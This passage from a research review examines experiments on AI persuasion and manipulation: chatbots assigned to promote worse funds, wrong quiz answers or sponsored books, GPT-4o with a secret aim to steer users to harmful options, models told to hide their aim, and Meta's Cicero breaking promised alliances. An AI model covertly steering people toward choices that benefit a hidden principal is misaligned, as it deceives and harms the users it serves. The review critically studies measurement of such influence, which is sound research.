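Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built a paid choice that has a right answer. Players receive 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decide how many units, x, to put into an index fund every period. Only then do they see the fees of the two companies that offer the fund. Provider A takes 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while B takes 6 units and 3%. The player ends up with

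A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × G

B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × G

where G depends only on how the index moves and is the same for both. Subtracting the second line from the first gives A a lead of (4 − 0.06x) × G. Provider A is therefore better for anyone who invests up to 66 units and B for anyone who invests 67 or more, whatever the index does and however the player feels about risk.

In the first group, 300 people chose without advice. In the others, players could exchange up to ten messages with an adviser, and a random draw decided which provider the adviser promoted. The chatbot was GPT-5 mini, a small model from OpenAI, and the researchers gave it no arguments to use. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the player chose the provider they promoted. The figures are the percentages of players who chose the better provider.

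| Adviser | Players | Adviser promotes the better provider | Adviser promotes the worse provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 63.7% (no promotion) | 63.7% (no promotion) |
| Chatbot | 600 | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the player's bank's | 600 | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person | 600 | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 200 | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Changing which provider the chatbot promoted shifted choices by 53 percentage points. The chatbot probably didn't promote the worse provider by mistake, because the same model picked the better one in 99% of 1,000 test cases when the researchers asked it which was better.

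The evidence that the chatbot beat human advisers is a little weaker. The researchers randomised which provider an adviser promoted, but not which kind of adviser a player met, because they ran the groups one after another over April and May 2026. Adjusting for players' characteristics hardly changed the results. The chatbot's lead over professionals was small, and it was not statistically significant when both promoted the worse provider.

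Players stood to lose very little real money by choosing the worse provider. G averages about 11, so the expected loss was at most about 9 pence, and close to zero for people who invested around 67 units. Few players would have thought it worth working out the formula to check what the chatbot told them.

Players also made little use of their freedom to ask questions. They most often sent one message, and few sent more than three, so the chatbot achieved its effect with very little conversation.

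### A quiz with a persuader

In a quiz, players may already know the answer, so they can weigh the machine's arguments against their own knowledge. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people for correct answers to ten two-option questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic that is well behind current ones. For each question, a random draw determined whether the persuader had to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

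People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

The study's headline measure is compliance, the share of questions on which people gave the target answer. Compliance was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders. A persuader with no effect would still score about 50%, because people would give the right answer about 70% of the time when it was the target and the wrong one about 30% of the time. Comparing people's accuracy with that of the solo group is a better way to measure influence.

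Claude's advantage over human persuaders in winning compliance began at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with every question. The decline came almost entirely from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues found that people who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it complied 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% for others. People who know more would be harder to persuade anyway, but the same comparison with human persuaders showed almost no difference (59.1% and 60.0%). So quiz takers seem to have trusted Claude less after catching it being wrong.

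Players don't have this defence in the two-option game, because they never see the payments the adversary has hidden. A talking machine has to make its case to the player, who may know that it is wrong.

The follow-up with DeepSeek v3 had a similar result. Compared with a new solo group, accuracy rose by 8.3 points when the model argued for right answers and fell by 17.5 when it argued for wrong ones. The model also became less persuasive as the quiz went on.

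### Disclosed and hidden aims

Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. In the fund experiment, players with the ordinary chatbot were not told its aim. Those with the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. This warning made no measurable difference, but players were not told which choice earned the bonus, so even suspicious players would not have known which one to avoid.

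A stronger kind of disclosure names the promoted options. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books each player saw were "sponsored". Afterwards, players could keep the book or take $1 instead. Each chat used one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

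Detection in the table is the share of the books a player named as promoted that were actually promoted. Players who noticed no promotion were given a score of zero.

| How players met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
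| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with the model told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect, so most of the influence came from what the model wrote. Labels and a warning lowered the share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This does not show that disclosure has no effect, because the margins of error allow for a reduction of about 12 points. The two versions were also tested on different people, the unlabelled one in January 2026 and the labelled one in February.

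Even so, more than half of the warned players chose a labelled book. In the one-round trust game described earlier, learning that an AI agent was selfish clearly reduced players' trust, but they had little other information. A chatbot that recommends a book also gives the player reasons to want it, and those reasons may be good regardless of who is paying. Salvi and colleagues suggest another explanation, that players saw the labels but did not connect them with how the chatbot argued.

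When told to hide its aim, the model wrote less one-sidedly, and its advantage over the neutral chat fell from 34 points to 14. It kept about 40% of its effect, while detection fell by roughly half. The instruction to stay unnoticed works somewhat like the quota in the two-option game, because it limits how strongly the machine can try to influence people.

Being steered cost these players little as well. The sponsored books were a random selection from those that matched the player's request, so on average they suited the player as well as the others. Between 61% and 70% of players in each group took the dollar anyway. Salvi and colleagues take the similar figures across groups as a sign that persuaded players were truly convinced, but it may only mean that most people in every group didn't care much about their book. After learning which books the chatbot had promoted, about 5% of players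 in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the dollar. (The researchers later found they could not deliver the books and paid out the retail price, but neither they nor the players knew this during the experiment.)

### Hypothetical choices and partly pretended stakes

Some harms would be unethical to cause, so researchers ask people to imagine the situation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three scenarios each. Each person's scenarios involved either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably did not exist, or a cheap one with a costly subscription. People rated the options before and after talking with GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

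One version of GPT-4o tried to help the user. A second had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good option. A third had the same scoring system and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Version | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
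| Secret aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Secret aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the helpful version, which would make the effect on purchases somewhat smaller but still large. The list of tactics did not increase the number of harmful switches. It may have made the model's hidden motive easier to notice, since 28.9% of people in the purchase scenarios mentioned signs of one without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the version without the list.

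Participants in this study could change their ratings with no real purchase or friendship at stake. The invented products had no brands or outside reviews, so people had little to rely on apart from a short description and the chatbot. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to what the same people would do with their own money.

Google DeepMind tried to get closer to real behaviour by deceiving people about the stakes. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The conversations covered public policy, investments and food supplements. Afterwards, people could give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group, invest some of it in their chosen strategy or put some towards a trial of a supplement. They believed these offers were real, but the researchers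 had invented the groups, funds and supplements.

People in the comparison group read cards instead of talking to the model. The model changed more beliefs than the cards did in policy and finance. In health the results were mixed, and one version of the model strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. When the measure was what people did with their money, the model had a significant advantage only in finance. Beliefs changed more readily than decisions about money, which is a reason for caution about studies that collect only ratings. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure.

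The cards also argued for one side, so this experiment measures how much more a conversation influences people than reading one-sided material does. The other experiments use different comparisons.

| Experiment | What the player stood to lose | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Greubel and colleagues | Real money, at most about 9 pence on average | No advice |
| Liu and colleagues | Real money for correct answers | Answering alone |
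| Salvi and colleagues | A better book, which players believed they would receive | Search page or neutral chat |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Part of a bonus, for invented causes and products | One-sided cards |
| Sabour and colleagues | Nothing | A helpful chatbot |

The choice of comparison matters as much as the stakes. Sabour and colleagues compare bad advice with good advice, which gives a larger effect than comparing bad advice with no advice. In the fund game, with the same players and chatbot, the effect is 53 points when bad advice is compared with good advice and 29 points when it is compared with none.

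### Bargaining and hidden roles

In negotiation games the machine is a player rather than an adviser, so it can win through its moves as well as its words. The best-known example is Cicero, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. *AI Deception* (2023) documents cases in which Cicero promised human players an alliance and then attacked them. Cicero's messages are evidence that it misled people, but we can't tell from them what those people would have done without the promises.

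Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people. The program consistently outplayed them through strategy, but it was poor at deception and persuasion, so its high scores, like those in rock-paper-scissors, weren't evidence of influence.

Bargaining for money would be easier to analyse. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people in groups of three traded chips and earned the value they gained. No group mixed people and models, so the results don't show how a model influences people. To find out, the researchers could give a model one of the three seats in randomly chosen groups, with a secret target such as buying one kind of chip cheaply, and compare the prices people accepted.

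Hidden-role games depend on working out who is lying. In Avalon, for instance, a secret minority of evil players tries to sabotage quests. Suppose two of five players are evil, Alice and Bob's quest fails, and then Carol and Dave's quest fails too. Each pair must contain one evil player, so Eve is good. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses a probability model for this sort of inference and a language model to talk. The program played on the good side and won 67% of its games against people. It had to get others to back its choice of team, but the win rate also depends on how well it spotted evil players.

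Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, put a small language model in each of 21 games of Mafia, in which players vote out people they suspect. The 64 human players knew that one player was a machine but not which one. The model won about as often as people did. Players identified it 59.6% of the time, compared with about 15% expected from guessing among about seven other players, though the researchers describe the players as struggling to identify it.

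Votes measure steering more directly than wins do. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) describes a program for Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia, that learned to choose its wording based on how it would change other players' responses. It is the closest conversational equivalent to the trained adversaries in earlier sections. Sixteen volunteers each played five games with six AI players, and they voted against this program less often than against the other AI players. Its words may have deflected suspicion, but the sample was small, and a program can also avoid votes by saying little that anyone would notice.

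### What in the conversation changed the choice?

Researchers can give a hundred people the same reward schedule but not the same open conversation, because the machine's replies depend on what each player writes. Hesitant players may draw longer and more forceful arguments from the machine, and they may also be easier to persuade. If the machine then succeeds more often in forceful conversations, the force may not be the reason. Length, confidence and factual detail also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

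Randomising whether the target is right gives some idea of how much sound argument contributes, since no sound argument can lead to the worse fund. In the fund game, the share of right choices fell by 29 percentage points when the target was wrong and rose by 24 when it was right. These figures are not directly comparable, because more people started out right than wrong, so wrong targets had more choices to change. The next table therefore gives the net change as a share of the choices that could have changed.

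| Persuader | Wrong choices corrected | Right choices spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, fund game | 65% | 46% |
| Ordinary person, fund game | 45% | 23% |
| Claude, quiz | 41% | 22% |
| Human, quiz | 26% | 11% |

On this measure, every persuader did better when it argued for the correct answer. Part of the difference may arise because people who start out wrong are less sure of themselves. The fund game allows a check on this, since most players preferred Provider B at first, whether or not it was better for them. When the chatbot promoted Provider A, it won over 64% of the B-choosers for whom A was better and 45% of those for whom A was worse. The check is only partial because the second group was more financially literate. Still, it suggests that being right helps, and that the chatbot could succeed about two thirds as often when it was wrong.

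It need not have lied to do so. An adviser promoting A to someone investing 100 units can truthfully say that A charges a third of what B does on each purchase, and leave out the 9% taken at the end. To separate such framing from false content, researchers have to control what the machine may say. Akbulut and colleagues told one version of Gemini to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and another to pursue the same aim without deceiving anyone or inventing facts. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained such cues, compared with 8.8% of the second's, but the two were about equally persuasive. In finance and health, the first version changed some beliefs more often. Together with Sabour and colleagues' finding that a list of tactics did not help, these results suggest that a model with an aim can influence people largely through ordinary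 argument and its choice of which facts to mention.

Other evidence comes from classifying the transcripts afterwards. In the book experiment, the model praised the sponsored books and attached warnings and caveats to other books far more often. Conversations in which it did this most were more likely to end with a sponsored choice. This resembles how the two-option adversary hid the other side's payments. The model rarely invented claims, and did so only about 3 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books. In the quiz, Claude's greater use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" was associated with higher compliance. Nobody randomised these features, so the associations suggest possible causes but don't establish them.

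Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each adviser had been. The ratings accounted for most of the chatbot's lead over people in one analysis, and about half of it in another that also controlled for style. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's advice, so it may have given higher ratings to its own style of writing. The ratings also don't explain what made the advice persuasive.

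Flattery is the least tested of these ingredients. Sabour and colleagues' tactic-using agent relied heavily on charm and on making users feel good, especially in the emotional scenarios, but no group in their study received the same arguments without the flattery. Researchers could create such a group by choosing players at random and having a second model remove compliments from each reply before they saw it. The conversation could stay open-ended, and flattery would be the only intended difference between the groups.

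*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) evaluates a machine's influence by comparing it with the effect of deliberative polling, rather than by classifying the machine's methods. In a deliberative poll, people discuss an issue with balanced information and then give their views again. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with language models. The comparison provides a standard for questions that have no right answer, but a machine could move people towards the same views as a deliberative poll using methods they would object to if they knew about them.

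## How influence is measured and what the measurements miss

In all of these games, the effect of the machine is a difference between two averages:

effect = average outcome with the machine − average outcome in the comparison.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, the best dynamic program got Q-learners to pick the target on 70% of trials. That is 20 percentage points above an even split, 15 above the rule of thumb that puts the target payments first, and 6 above the best fixed schedule.

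### What each comparison can answer

Comparing players' choices with chance shows whether they prefer the target. This comparison needs no extra players, but it counts any preference people already had as the machine's influence. It also makes little sense outside the two-option game, since nobody expects people to invest or cooperate at random.

Comparing players on the machine's schedule with players on a random schedule with the same budget shows whether the machine's choices mattered. If the researchers assign players at random and run both groups at the same time, the effects of boredom, habits and a preference for the left-hand side cancel out. This comparison comes closest to measuring influence itself.

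Comparing the adversary with a fixed schedule of payments shows whether reacting to the player helps it. The strictest version is a yoked control, in which researchers replay the payments that the adversary assigned to one player to a second player. The second player gets the same payments in the same order, but they were timed to someone else's choices. If the second player's bias were just as high, the adversary's reactions to the first player would have added nothing. In the trust task, replaying the repayment percentages of MAX, the trustee trained for high earnings, would also keep their average the same.

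Comparing a trained machine with a hand-made rule shows whether training added anything that a psychologist could not have written down. The result depends on how good the rule is, because almost any trained program can beat a poor one.

Comparing the machine with a human influencer shows whether it does better than a person, given the information, time and pay that the person had. The experiment also needs a group that nobody tries to influence, because the machine can do better than the human without persuading anyone. For example, the machine might have no effect while the human puts people off.

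### What the outcome measures count

| Measure | Natural baseline | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Picks under a random schedule, or 50% if there are no such data | How far choices moved towards the target | Whether the player lost by it |
| Errors | The same stimuli in random order | How often players did what they were trying not to do | Whether habit, haste or inattention was the cause |
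| Machine's earnings | A machine that repays the same share in random order | Whether the machine reached its goal | Whether players behaved differently |
| Earnings gap | The same | How equal the result was | Whether both sides did well or badly |
| Cooperation rate | A partner that chooses at random | How willing players were to cooperate | Whether they trusted the partner or just copied it |

Bias, errors and cooperation are counts of what players do, while earnings also depend on what the machine does. In the trust task, the trustee earns 3I(1 − r), where I is the investment and r the share repaid. Write I₀ and r₀ for a round with the comparison trustee, and I₁ and r₁ for a round with the adversary. The adversary's extra earnings are

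3(1 − r₁)(I₁ − I₀) + 3I₀(r₀ − r₁).

In a trust game, a trustee can earn more even when the investor sends less. Suppose the investor sends the comparison trustee 10 units, which are tripled to 30, and the trustee returns half and earns 15. The investor sends the adversary 9 units, which are tripled to 27, and the adversary returns a third and earns 18. The smaller investment lowers the adversary's earnings by 2 units, and returning a smaller share raises them by 5, so it earns 3 units more than the comparison trustee. Only the 2-unit loss reflects a change in the investor's behaviour.

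### One average, two very different groups

An average can also hide who moved. The table gives invented results for two groups of ten people who played the two-option game.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Target picks per player (%) | 62, 65, 67, 69, 70, 70, 72, 73, 75, 77 | 44, 47, 49, 51, 53, 56, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Mean | 70 | 70 |
| Median | 70 | 54.5 |
| Standard deviation | 4.5 | 26 |

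In group A, everyone leans towards the target. The spread is about what chance would produce if all ten players had the same 70% tendency, since 100 independent picks at that rate have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. In group B, the adversary seems to have captured four players completely and left the other six alone. (If the unaffected players split their picks evenly, at least 40% of the group must shift completely to produce a mean of 70%.)

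Anyone trying to protect people from such a machine would need to know which kind of group they had. In group A, a small change to the game might help everybody a little. In group B, it would be most important to find out how the four players differ from the others, and the group average would badly understate the adversary's effect on them.

The real players who faced RaCaS, the hand-written program that won the competition, fell between these extremes, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues published a histogram of the players' biases and found that excluding everyone who picked one side more than 95% of the time made no significant difference, so the 69.8% average does not depend on a few extreme players. Dezfouli and colleagues base their conclusion about the two-option game on the average, but they released the anonymised data, so other researchers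 can work out the distribution.

Researchers need to compare a histogram of the steered players with one of the comparison group, because the steered players might have had strong preferences without an adversary too. If half of a group would have settled on each side and the adversary switched two fifths of those on the non-target side, the mean would rise to 70%, but most of the players who stuck to the target would have done so anyway. Even with both histograms, researchers can't tell exactly how far each person moved, because nobody can play their first game both with and without the adversary.

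### Change, loss, awareness and objection

People often describe a successful adversary as having "manipulated" or "exploited" its players. Those words imply that the players' behaviour changed, that they lost by it, that they did not notice, and that they would object. Each of these claims needs its own data, and the comparisons above establish only the first.

To measure loss, researchers need the player's own earnings and a benchmark to compare them with. In the two-option game, even a player with a 100% bias earns no less than one who plays at random. People who faced RaCaS earned about as much as they would have by chance but less than people who faced the other entries, so whether they "lost" depends on which benchmark is used. The trust task has a more obvious benchmark, because an investor can always keep the money.

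Claims about awareness often rest on weak evidence. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call their players "unsuspecting" but report no data on what those players noticed. Dezfouli and colleagues don't report asking their players about this. In the experiment on harmful purchases, 97.5% of people found the honest chatbot helpful, compared with 86.8% for the chatbot with a secret aim and 78.9% for the one that also had a list of manipulation tactics. Sabour and colleagues take the high ratings as a sign that most participants were unaware of the manipulation. But people can find a chatbot helpful and still know it has a hidden motive, and the researchers did not ask about hidden motives directly.

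Salvi and colleagues asked players to name the books they thought the chatbot had promoted. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), all the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. When asked after the last round whether they had doubted that these opponents were AI systems, 204 of the 2,227 people who answered (9.2%) said they had. Asking at the end is sensible because the question can no longer change how people play.

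Researchers who ask steered players whether something was pushing them towards one side should also ask the comparison group. If 30% of steered players said yes, but so did 25% of players under a random schedule, most of those answers would probably be guesses or general suspicion. Asking which side the program favoured has a similar problem, because a player who picked left most of the time may answer "left" for that reason alone.

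People can notice pressure without understanding it. One participant interviewed for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". A yes-or-no question would miss this partial awareness.

Whether players would object is the least studied of the four. Dezfouli and colleagues had participants agree to a consent form but do not report what it said about the adversary. Smith and colleagues come closer to measuring objection. In their main experiment, 488 people sought advice from a language model with a hidden harmful aim, and some used an interface that pointed out the model's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Compared with the others, their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's aim, and they judged the model less ethical and less well-intentioned. This suggests that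 many of the others would have objected if they had known. However, being told that they were being manipulated could by itself have lowered people's ratings.

In a cleaner test, researchers would tell players after the game, in neutral words, what the machine was trying to do. They could then ask whether the players would have agreed to play on those terms, and let them revise a choice that still mattered. Players would probably answer differently about MAX than about FAIR, the trustee trained for equal earnings, although both steer people. Some might also object to a program even if it had cost them no money.

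### Who stays in the data

Excluding people because of something the treatment could have affected can bias a comparison, even in a randomised experiment. The cut-off of 32 errors in the go/no-go task is one example. A subtler one is in the bargaining experiment, where the researchers asked players after the final round to identify their opponents' labels and excluded those who got them wrong. The labels had been on the screen throughout, so the excluded players were probably the ones who had taken least notice of them. A label is unlikely to affect someone who ignores it, so the result may overstate the effect on players in general. The researchers had also asked about the labels before play began, and excluding people based on that answer would have been safer because the game could not yet have affected it.

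Adaptive allocation, as in the Choice Engineering Competition, also distorts averages. If an entry was unlucky early on, the organisers dropped it and its average stayed too low, while an entry with a lucky start got more players, who brought its average closer to its true value. The losing entries' averages therefore tend to be too low, though probably only slightly. For an entry with 150 players, whose biases have a standard deviation of 11 points, the average has a standard error of 0.9 points, so luck would seldom move it by more than two points. Testing the winner and a few losers again on new players would remove the problem.

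### Small stakes and short games

Players in the two-option game had only cents at stake, and it isn't clear how this affected the results. People with little to gain may be easier to steer because they don't bother to explore, or harder to steer because they click without looking at the payments. Researchers could find out by multiplying the payments by ten for a random half of the players.

A longer game can also increase or reduce a machine's influence. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the extortionate program won more cooperation over time from students who knew what it was. A session of 100 quick choices may end before players become suspicious, or before a slow method of steering them has time to work.

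Dezfouli and colleagues measured behaviour only while the adversary was running. Adding 50 trials with randomly placed payments at the end would show how quickly the preference fades. A bias that disappears within ten trials would be much less worrying than one that people carry into the next game.

### Whether the players are people

The 2020 experiments recruited their players on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), as the competition did. The 2020 data predate chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the players were not language models, but MTurk already had a reputation for careless and fraudulent responses. In newer experiments, a language model may also be helping or replacing the participant. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys coherently and passed standard checks.

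Estimates of how often this happens vary a great deal:

| Source | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Written answers that looked like a language model's work | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | People failing at least one of five tests for AI agents | 6% | 41% |
| Prolific-funded study | Responses that a detection tool flagged | Not given separately | About 16% |

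*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025, relying mainly on signs such as copying and pasting. It found people using chatbots to write answers, but no agents operating the browser on their own. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) looked for such agents and also gave its tests to 211 people in person. Of these, 2.4% failed, which is not significantly different from Prolific's 6%. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers the Prolific-funded study and reports that the tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 other companies. The study's lead author, a Prolific employee, thinks the MTurk cases were mostly old-fashioned scripts because their answers were so poor. Westwood objects that outside researchers can't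 examine the tool.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others have overstated the danger. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. But the studies in the table consistently found MTurk far worse than Prolific, so the choice of platform matters more than whether researchers recruit online.

False players could bias an influence experiment in either direction. Suppose that in a two-option game real people pick the target 70% of the time, but 41% of the players are scripts that choose at random. The measured bias would be about 62%. If the false players were instead language models that the adversary could steer to the target 94% of the time, as happened with some older models, it would be about 80%. That is an extreme case, because those adversaries had trained on the models they faced. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found such a shift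 in real data when they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Removing the suspect responses cut the average rating on MTurk from 2.33 to 1.22, close to the rating from people tested in person.

Detecting false players is harder in a game than in a survey, because most games record only clicks and response times. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine AI agents through a survey 40 times each. Written answers distinguished the agents from people much better than timing did. The agents built from free software, which cost nothing to run beyond electricity, came closest to human timing. A game could therefore end with one open question, such as "Did anything about the game seem odd to you?" The answers would help to identify false players and give some evidence of awareness.

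Response times may still help detect bots in a fast game like go/no-go. People usually have a few very slow responses, and each response time tends to be similar to the one before it. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, reported that several of 39 Prolific participants in a reaction-time task lacked some of these features. The researchers did not confirm that any of these participants was a bot, and different participants lacked different features, so the evidence is only suggestive.

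Comprehension questions are a common safeguard against bots. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), a study of another money game, describes its comprehension test as a major barrier to them. Xu and Malkin's review of earlier work suggests otherwise, since language models may answer such questions better than people do. Such checks also miss a real person who asks a chatbot for advice on a second device. That would be tedious in a game of 100 quick picks but easy in a ten-round trust task, where it could change the decisions the adversary is trying to influence.

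### Replication

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of any of the three 2020 experiments with human players. The closest thing to a replication is for the two-option game, in which RaCaS produced almost the same bias. This makes it more believable that a program can shift choices by 20 points, but it doesn't test the trained adversary. The go/no-go and trust results have no similar support.

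In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 MTurk experiments published in *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018. They found a significant effect in the same direction in 54% of them, and the effects averaged 45% of their original size. The sample was not random, because it consisted mostly of the 12 studies that forecasters thought most likely to replicate and the 12 they thought least likely. The adversary experiments, which *PNAS* published in 2020, probably have better odds of replicating, since all their results had P values below 0.001, while the repeated studies only had to be below 0.05. Their effects could still shrink, and at 45% of its original size, the go/no-go effect would be one extra error per player.

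Holzmeister and colleagues generally recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original. By that standard, a replication of the two-option experiment would need about 35 players with the adversary and 35 with a random schedule, if its players varied as much as RaCaS's did. A replication of the go/no-go experiment would need roughly 525 in each group if the original effect was 0.3 standard deviations. The original had 139 players with the adversary.

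MTurk closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026), so nobody can repeat the experiments on the original pool of workers. If the original adversary did worse with players recruited elsewhere, the 2020 effect might have been a fluke, or the learner model might not fit the new players (another case of covariate shift). To tell these explanations apart, a replication could record ordinary play in the new pool, train a second adversary on that data, and randomly assign players to the old adversary, the new one or a random schedule.

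## Using the results to model adversarial interaction between people and machines

Security specialists prepare for attacks by writing a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The games make it possible to write one for a machine that steers people. Dezfouli and colleagues present their method as a general framework, and three lines cover its main parts:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, c_t)

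a_t ~ P(a | x_t)

c_t = π(h_t), where π maximises the average of Σ g(a_t, c_t) within a budget.

The first two lines are the learner model, in which the person's state, x, sets the probability, P, of each action, a. The third line describes the machine, which has the aim g and uses h, the information it has received, to choose each c, such as a payment or the next shape.

Designers choose g but must estimate f and P from recorded play. Most doubts about applying the results elsewhere concern those two estimates.

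### An app that times its bonuses

In a hypothetical example, the owner of a delivery app wants couriers to work north of a river rather than south of it, while offering the same number of bonuses on each side. This is about as close to the two-option game as a real business could come.

| Part | Two-option game | Delivery app | What the laboratory does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | More picks of one side | More shifts in the north | That steering works when the owner also wants profit and loyal couriers |
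| Knowledge | Picks and payments so far | Months of routes, hours and earnings | That richer personal data make steering stronger |
| Control | Every payment | Bonuses, but not tips, traffic or rival apps | That timing matters when other rewards compete with it |
| Budget | 25 payments per side | Equal bonuses north and south | That a company would accept such a limit |
| Feedback | One pick every few seconds | A few shifts a week | That effects last from one shift to the next |
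| The person's options | Left or right | Also quitting, or asking other couriers | That people stay and decide alone |

An app that shows all its bonuses on a map can't "burn" them as the adversary does in the two-option game, because couriers would see what they had missed. To do that, the app would have to show each courier only the bonuses nearby.

The budget is just as doubtful. Without a quota, the owner could pay more in the north, and couriers who moved there would be better off. A regulator who looked only for clever timing would miss this simpler influence.

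### Steering as a change in resting points

Couriers could not easily tell whether such an app was steering them. George and colleagues propose a way for an outsider to find out from records of behaviour. They fitted four-unit networks to choices in the two-option and go/no-go tasks, then examined the networks' fixed points.

*Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) defines a fixed point in the usual way, as a state in which a network remains as long as its input is constant and nothing disturbs it. The Q-learning formula has simple examples. If a player keeps picking left, Q_left moves towards 0 when no pick is paid and towards 1 when every pick is paid. Each repeated event has its own fixed point, and a fixed point that nearby states move towards is called an attractor. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024) had already studied attractors in small networks fitted to human choices, in *Characterizing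 attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*.

George and colleagues write a resting point as L*. The last column is based on the assumption that L* is the log-odds of picking the option in question, or of pressing the key, so an L* of 0 means a 50% chance.

| Repeated event | L* in normal play | L* with an adversary | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking one option without reward | −0.24 | +1.11 | 44% to 75% |
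| Seeing a no-go shape | −2.81 | +1.32 | 6% to 79% |

On this reading, a long run of unrewarded picks would normally leave a player slightly inclined to switch, but against the adversary the player would keep choosing the same option three times in four. Q-learning can't produce that result. Its log-odds of choosing left are β(Q_left − Q_right), so once unrewarded picks have reduced Q_left to zero, they equal −βQ_right, which is never positive. Log-odds that settle above zero suggest another process, such as a habit of repeating picks.

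The go/no-go figures look much larger than the change in behaviour that Dezfouli and colleagues recorded, where errors on no-go trials rose from about 27% to 33% at most. A large shift in a fixed point may still go with a small change in behaviour, because a fixed point is the state approached over an endless run of identical events. No-go shapes make up a tenth of the task, so players never get near that point.

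### Who is susceptible?

George and colleagues report a correlation of −0.60 between a person's baseline dynamics and their susceptibility to steering, so baseline differences would account for about 36% of the variation in susceptibility (0.60 squared). The slope was −0.86, so someone whose baseline was one unit higher shifted about 0.86 units less. George and colleagues also class 36% of people as resistant, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence. These people were nearly indifferent at baseline.

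The paper's two abstracts do not define susceptibility. If it means the change from a person's baseline, a negative correlation would appear even if the baseline predicted nothing, because people whose baseline estimates are low by chance will seem to rise more than people whose estimates are high by chance. If baseline and final scores were unrelated and had equal spread, the slope would be −1 and the correlation −0.71, which isn't far from the reported values. Predicting the final state, or how often people pick the target, would avoid this problem.

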